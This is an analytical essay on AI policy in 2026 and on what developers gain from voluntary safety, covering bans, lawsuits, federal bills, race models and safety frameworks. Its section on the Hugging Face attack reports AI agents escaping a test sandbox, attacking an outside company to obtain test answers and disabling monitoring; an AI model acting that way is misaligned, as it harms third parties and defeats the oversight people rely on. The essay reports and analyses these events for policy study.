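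The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It followed a scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of people without their consent. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop this.

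This ban is the best example in AI of a restriction that an ordinary safeguard might have prevented, since other large developers already refused such requests. It may last for decades, but it places almost no burden on careful developers. Despite the scandal over one use, European lawmakers gave the rest of the industry more time to comply with other rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that added the ban also postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

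### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated system where OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the test answers. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and more monitoring.

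State officials of both parties responded within weeks. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Fifteen Republican attorneys general jointly demanded information and the preservation of evidence, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta, a Democrat, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

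Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI's careless development of dangerous models is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. His second is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices. He alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

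The penalties may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. California can seek $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, but counting each misled customer would make it much larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over profits and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could slow development for years, but the court has not ruled.

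The suit partly supports the worry that voluntary safety measures create legal trouble. Bonta uses OpenAI's public promises as evidence of deception. According to Boone, he also cites the company's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less to quote if OpenAI had made no promises and published no reports. But the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is central to the deception charge, and OpenAI could have closed it by disclosing more. Cruise also made its position worse by disclosing too little after its crash.

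The effect of the attack on public opinion is harder to judge. Pew finished its 2026 survey about three weeks before OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so its next survey will provide a comparison, but many other things will have happened by then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, in a week of prominent warnings about AI, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings. No one seems to have published a survey of the same people's views on AI just before and just after the attack.

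### From a voluntary review to three strong bills

Washington's attitude had begun to change before the attack. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump had cancelled a requirement for companies to submit safety tests. But in June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. CIO Dive reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long.

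Anthropic's announcement about a model it was withholding from general release as a precaution did more to change federal policy than any accident had by then. The warning effect may work on governments as well as individuals. But officials were also learning of a real capability, and would have learned of it eventually even if the company had said nothing.

Congress moved from weak proposals to strong ones within six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years. Its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the attack, so they must have written most of the bill before the announcement. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules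 for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits and reports of serious incidents among the bill's requirements.

Campaigners then used the attack to call for more regulation. In a September letter to the Senate published by the AI regulation campaign group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and demanded binding government standards. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for a vote on their AI bill that month. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had passed House committees, but none had yet reached the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

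*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
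| Main requirement | Binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Evaluation, without binding federal standards |
| Republican sponsors | One | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people, and it would let the government limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

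None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The attack on Hugging Face probably contributed to that shift, as did the November elections, which also came in between. The White House has tightened its own demands without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, and that a White House body has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If they are right, a voluntary 30-day review turned into something close to compulsory approval in half a year, much faster than American nuclear rules tightened.

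### What the midterm elections showed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent campaign issue for candidates of both parties (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Candidates talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. A developer's safeguards can do a lot to address concerns about chatbots, but very little to address those about jobs or electricity bills.

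Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided many votes, outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups favouring safety rules did well, but this is weak evidence about voters' priorities, because Democrats won widely that year and a group could have a good record just by backing them. The article still judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would have to sign it.

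Politicians may act on AI even if few people vote on it, because they respond to what they expect at the next election. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Opponents of a law would need to believe that voters don't hold such views strongly. Pew's figures give some support to this belief, since concern has hardly changed in three years while use has risen by half.

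### Whether any of this is a durable restriction

The table lists the main measures by what they limit and what prompted them.

| Measure | What prompted it | What it limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York moratorium | Electricity bills, natural resources | Buildings | Ends July 2027 |
| California chatbot law | Teenagers' suicides | A use | In force |
| EU nudification ban | Sexual images made without consent | A use | In force |
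| Federal review before release | Mythos's capabilities | Models | Voluntary on paper |
| Three federal bills | Mythos, then the summer's incidents | Models | Not passed |

Judged by the earlier cases, AI does not yet face a lasting restriction on its main products. Europe has kept most modified crops out of its fields for 28 years, and England's fracking moratorium has lasted seven. New York's order has run for less than five months. It looks more like the halt to drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which ended within months, because it has a fixed end date and calls for new rules. With the 10% discount rate and 80% loss of profit used earlier, a one-year nationwide halt would cost a developer 7.6% of its product's value, compared with 80% for a permanent one. New York's order costs far less because it affects only new buildings in one state.

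The two limits on uses will probably last, but they resemble the safety rules that most industries follow. Companies can comply and keep nearly all of their customers.

A licensing law would matter more, even if officials approved every model at first. The MONITOR Act would give American officials a power over AI models similar to the one that let five European governments block genetically modified crops without passing a ban. Americans depend on AI more than Europeans depended on those crops, which should make officials reluctant to use that power against the whole industry. They would have less reason to hesitate to use it against a single developer after a serious accident.

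## What AI developers gain from voluntary safety

Companies in most industries have three commercial reasons to make their products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish carelessness. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that all three apply to AI companies, but more weakly than elsewhere. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Since then, AI companies have gained large business customers and faced lawsuits and their first regulators, so all three reasons have become stronger.

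### Which gains a developer keeps

Free riding affects only some of the gains from safety spending.

| Gain from safety | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Sales to customers who want reliable products | Mostly the developer |
| Lower liability and insurance costs | The developer, for harm that a court would make it pay for |
| Easier recruitment | Mostly the developer |
| Influence over later rules | Partly shared, because the rules also bind rivals |
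| Lower risk of an industry-wide restriction | Shared with every rival |

Customer demand seems to steer safety work towards faults that customers notice. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The largest group, 39%, covered better ways to train models on human feedback, a method that began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more helpful. No paper dealt specifically with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study those dangers. Two years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. The 2024 review left out unpublished research, so the companies may have studied the problem privately.

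A safeguard that makes a model more reliable is easier to sell than one that limits what the buyer may do with it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the US government's request to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government cancelled Anthropic's contract and OpenAI took it up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*.

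A developer that reduces its legal liability keeps the savings, because courts judge companies separately. California is suing only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Insurers could turn a lower risk of lawsuits into a yearly saving by charging lower premiums, but in the earlier example this saving was smaller than what a developer lost by adopting safety measures alone.

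Delaney and colleagues expected companies with good safety reputations to attract the best staff. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about people leaving. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Joe Benton, who had left one of its safety teams, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Both had worked for the developer that talks most about caution, but they objected to a race that no single employer could end. Resignations get more news coverage than ordinary hiring, however, so Anthropic's reputation may still attract more researchers than the company loses.

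Early safeguards can also become a model for later laws. Anthropic (2026) writes that the principles behind voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's rivals must follow these rules too, but Anthropic already had the staff and procedures. But a company can also influence rules without a safety record. PPC Land reports that President Trump delayed his June order on reviewing new models and signed the shorter version only after the industry objected.

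In the earlier example of five firms with a shared reputation, if only one firm adopts a safeguard, the value of its product falls from 6.00 to 5.66. The other benefits in the table would make up for that loss if they raised the firm's yearly profit by about 6%, since 6.00/5.66 is 1.06. If the year's delay also let rivals take a tenth of the firm's later profit, the benefits would have to raise yearly profit by about 18%.

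### What delay costs when rivals do not wait

Askell and colleagues describe several advantages of being first. An early company can secure scarce chips and researchers, and its customers may find it hard to switch later. But a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, see what buyers want and wait for clearer regulations. Askell and colleagues cite studies arguing that the later company often does better, and accept that being first in AI may not be an advantage at all.

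Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer can hold back a product without ruining its business. Less than six months after it withheld its Mythos model from general release, a leaked draft of its share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). These valuations depend on much besides safety. Anthropic gave up sales while Mythos was unavailable to the public, but it kept developing new models and stayed competitive.

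Stopping development would probably set a developer back more than postponing a release. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If each model speeds up work on the next one, a developer that stops for six months may end up more than six months behind.

### Why competition can reduce safety

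*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. The first company to succeed wins a large prize, while a catastrophe harms every company, whichever one causes it.

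A company that moves resources from safety to speed gets the full benefit of being more likely to build AGI first, but its rivals and the public bear much of the added risk. A company without rivals has less reason to hurry. Splitting the same total resources among more companies therefore shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner but with a higher risk of catastrophe.

With enough competitors, companies keep racing even if each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an example with invented numbers, AGI causes a catastrophe half the time. The winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every company loses 20 if there is one. If three equally fast companies race, each expects to gain 6.7 (50/3 − 10), but if eight race, each expects to lose 3.75 (50/8 − 10). A company that drops out of the eight-way race expects to lose 10, because the other seven carry on and it can no longer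 win. In this example, companies expect a loss from racing once there are more than five of them. The actual model has a similar cut-off, although the danger there also rises with the number of companies.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of companies is below the cut-off, it also makes AGI safer, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. If the number is above the cut-off, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies.

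A selfish company in this model may want the law to slow every company down, because it could then spend more on safety without falling behind its competitors. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the university's public policy school, Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not come from concern for the public. According to the same article, if one company convincingly promises to slow down, its competitors should slow down too.

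The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that a promise by one developer to slow down achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much computing power to spend on advancing from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule makes all three go at the pace that is best for them jointly, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way.

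Gan separates three reasons for developers to rush: they fear losing the prize, they discount the future by 0.25% a month, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates. If only the last two applied, a developer would accept another month's delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by more than 0.0075 (three times 0.0025). At racing speed, a month's delay lowers it by 0.083, eleven times as much, so developers must be refusing to wait because they fear losing the prize.

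These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose that speed. When the risk at full speed is 75%, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The share falls to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25%.

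Both models are about catastrophe, but the shared risk of an industry-wide ban creates the same problem.

### How the companies' safety frameworks have changed

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models and adding safeguards as the models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included a promise, quoted by PC Gamer, to pause training more powerful models if the company could not provide the required safeguards in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

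| Date | Company | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels and a plan for deceptive models | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | New research areas, such as models that hide their abilities | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | First use of stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
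| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Promise to pause dropped |

OpenAI said it would make the exception only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind argued that some precautions do society little good unless every leading developer takes them.

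Anthropic gave three reasons for its 2026 revision. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one developer could not meet the highest security standards alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

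GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It moved some of the more demanding ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers nonetheless think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

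The frameworks spread as Anthropic had hoped, and so did some affordable safeguards. Anthropic says it met its stricter standard for chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, and some other developers have added similar filters to block dangerous biological content. But all three companies now make some of their most expensive safeguards depend on what rivals do. So Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' idea that one company's caution makes others cautious seems to hold for affordable measures, but much less for those that might make a company lose its lead.

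### The calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every developer admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Evaluators are important to these later steps because companies would otherwise have to take one another's word. Askell and colleagues had listed trust between developers among the conditions for cooperation, along with small losses for a company that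 cooperates when others don't. An evaluator inside each company could detect cheating before the honest companies had fallen far behind.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Dario Amodei wanted the government to issue waivers so that companies could coordinate without breaking antitrust rules, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

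Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to prove that the leaders' public statements amounted to an agreement. If they succeed, the law will forbid the agreements that would let a company slow down without losing its lead, and will allow it to slow down only by itself.

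On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Gan notes that it includes no penalties or limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would therefore not slow the race, though audits could still reduce risk by making developers work harder on safety. Even if every developer spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

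### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

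The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

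Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. But less than a month earlier, Altman had promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and those evaluators will learn much less if employees fear being fired for talking to them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. It also has a practical reason to learn about safety problems early. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems.

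### Three doubts about safety-minded companies

Some critics think that talking about safety increases the fear it is supposed to calm. The experiments described earlier found that precautions alarmed people only slightly, if at all, but they did not test a chief executive's prediction of disaster, which might frighten people more. Americans were just as concerned about AI in June 2026 as in 2023, despite years of warnings from company leaders. That is evidence against a large effect, although the survey came before the calls for a slowdown in July and September.

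Some people also suspect that developers want strict rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would renew this accusation. Fixed costs favour large companies. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Some versions of the Chicago model also suggest that fewer competitors would make the race safer, so a company seeking safety and one seeking a monopoly might recommend the same policy.

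The details of the proposed rules are better evidence than guesses about motives. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies that are not building the most advanced models. New York's law applies only to large developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These exemptions protect most start-ups but do little for a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders.

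The evidence is stronger for the complaint that companies drop safeguards when they become burdensome. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause after less than two and a half years, before it had to act on it. But days later it kept its limits on military use and lost a government contract as a result. OpenAI also lost time when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. So companies sometimes bear limited losses for safety, but none has yet accepted an open-ended delay while its rivals continued.

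### Policies that could make safety pay

Governments can change these incentives by making careless companies bear more of the harm they cause, or by requiring rival companies to adopt safety measures at the same time.

| Policy | Gain that it makes private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm avoided | A company can't pay more than it owns |
| Disclosure and audits | A better reputation than rivals | Companies may promise less |
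| Safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits | No reward for exceeding the standard |
| Antitrust guidance | None directly, but rivals can act together | May not stop private lawsuits |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the prospect of a shared disaster may not slow a race. A company suffers the disaster whether it or a rival causes it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice between going first and waiting. Liability makes the size matter, because only the company responsible has to pay. This works best for harm that is large enough to matter but small enough for the company to afford. The SAFE AI Act would impose this kind of liability.

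Safety can win customers only if customers can tell which developers are safer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

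The audits should help most, because they can check what a company did and not just what its framework says it intends to do. Incident reports also reduce a secretive company's advantage over an honest one. The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, far less than the third of a year's profit needed to change a firm's decision in the five-firm example.

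Enforcing a company's own promises can also encourage it to make weaker ones. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to help meet such legal requirements. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets instead of hard commitments. Anthropic does not cite the law as a reason for this change, but any developer now has a legal reason to keep its ambitions out of the document that the state enforces. A minimum standard for all developers would reduce this problem.

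A safe harbour protects companies that meet a recognised standard from some lawsuits. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a legal defence against claims over stolen data if they follow an accepted cybersecurity framework. An AI developer would keep the whole benefit of such protection, so it would have a reason to adopt the standard even if its rivals didn't.

It is hard to choose the standard a developer must meet to qualify for a safe harbour from liability. Suppose a developer already meets the standard, and a further $5 million safeguard would prevent $20 million of expected harm. The developer would buy the safeguard if it had to pay for the harm, but not if it were fully protected from liability. Standards for AI also go out of date quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight,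 then adding detailed rules as safety practices mature. A safe harbour based on broad principles would stay relevant for longer, but a developer would be less sure that it qualified.

**Antitrust guidance.** The five firms in the earlier example would all gain by adopting the safeguard together, even without a new penalty or reward. But companies may not discuss doing so if they fear an antitrust lawsuit. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

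Antitrust regulators could issue guidance on which joint safety activities carry little legal risk, such as sharing test methods or reports of attacks. An agreement to limit the speed of development would be harder to approve, because it restricts competition directly. Guidance also covers only the government's own enforcement plans, so customers could still sue. A law requiring every developer to test for longer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it separately have not made an agreement with one another.
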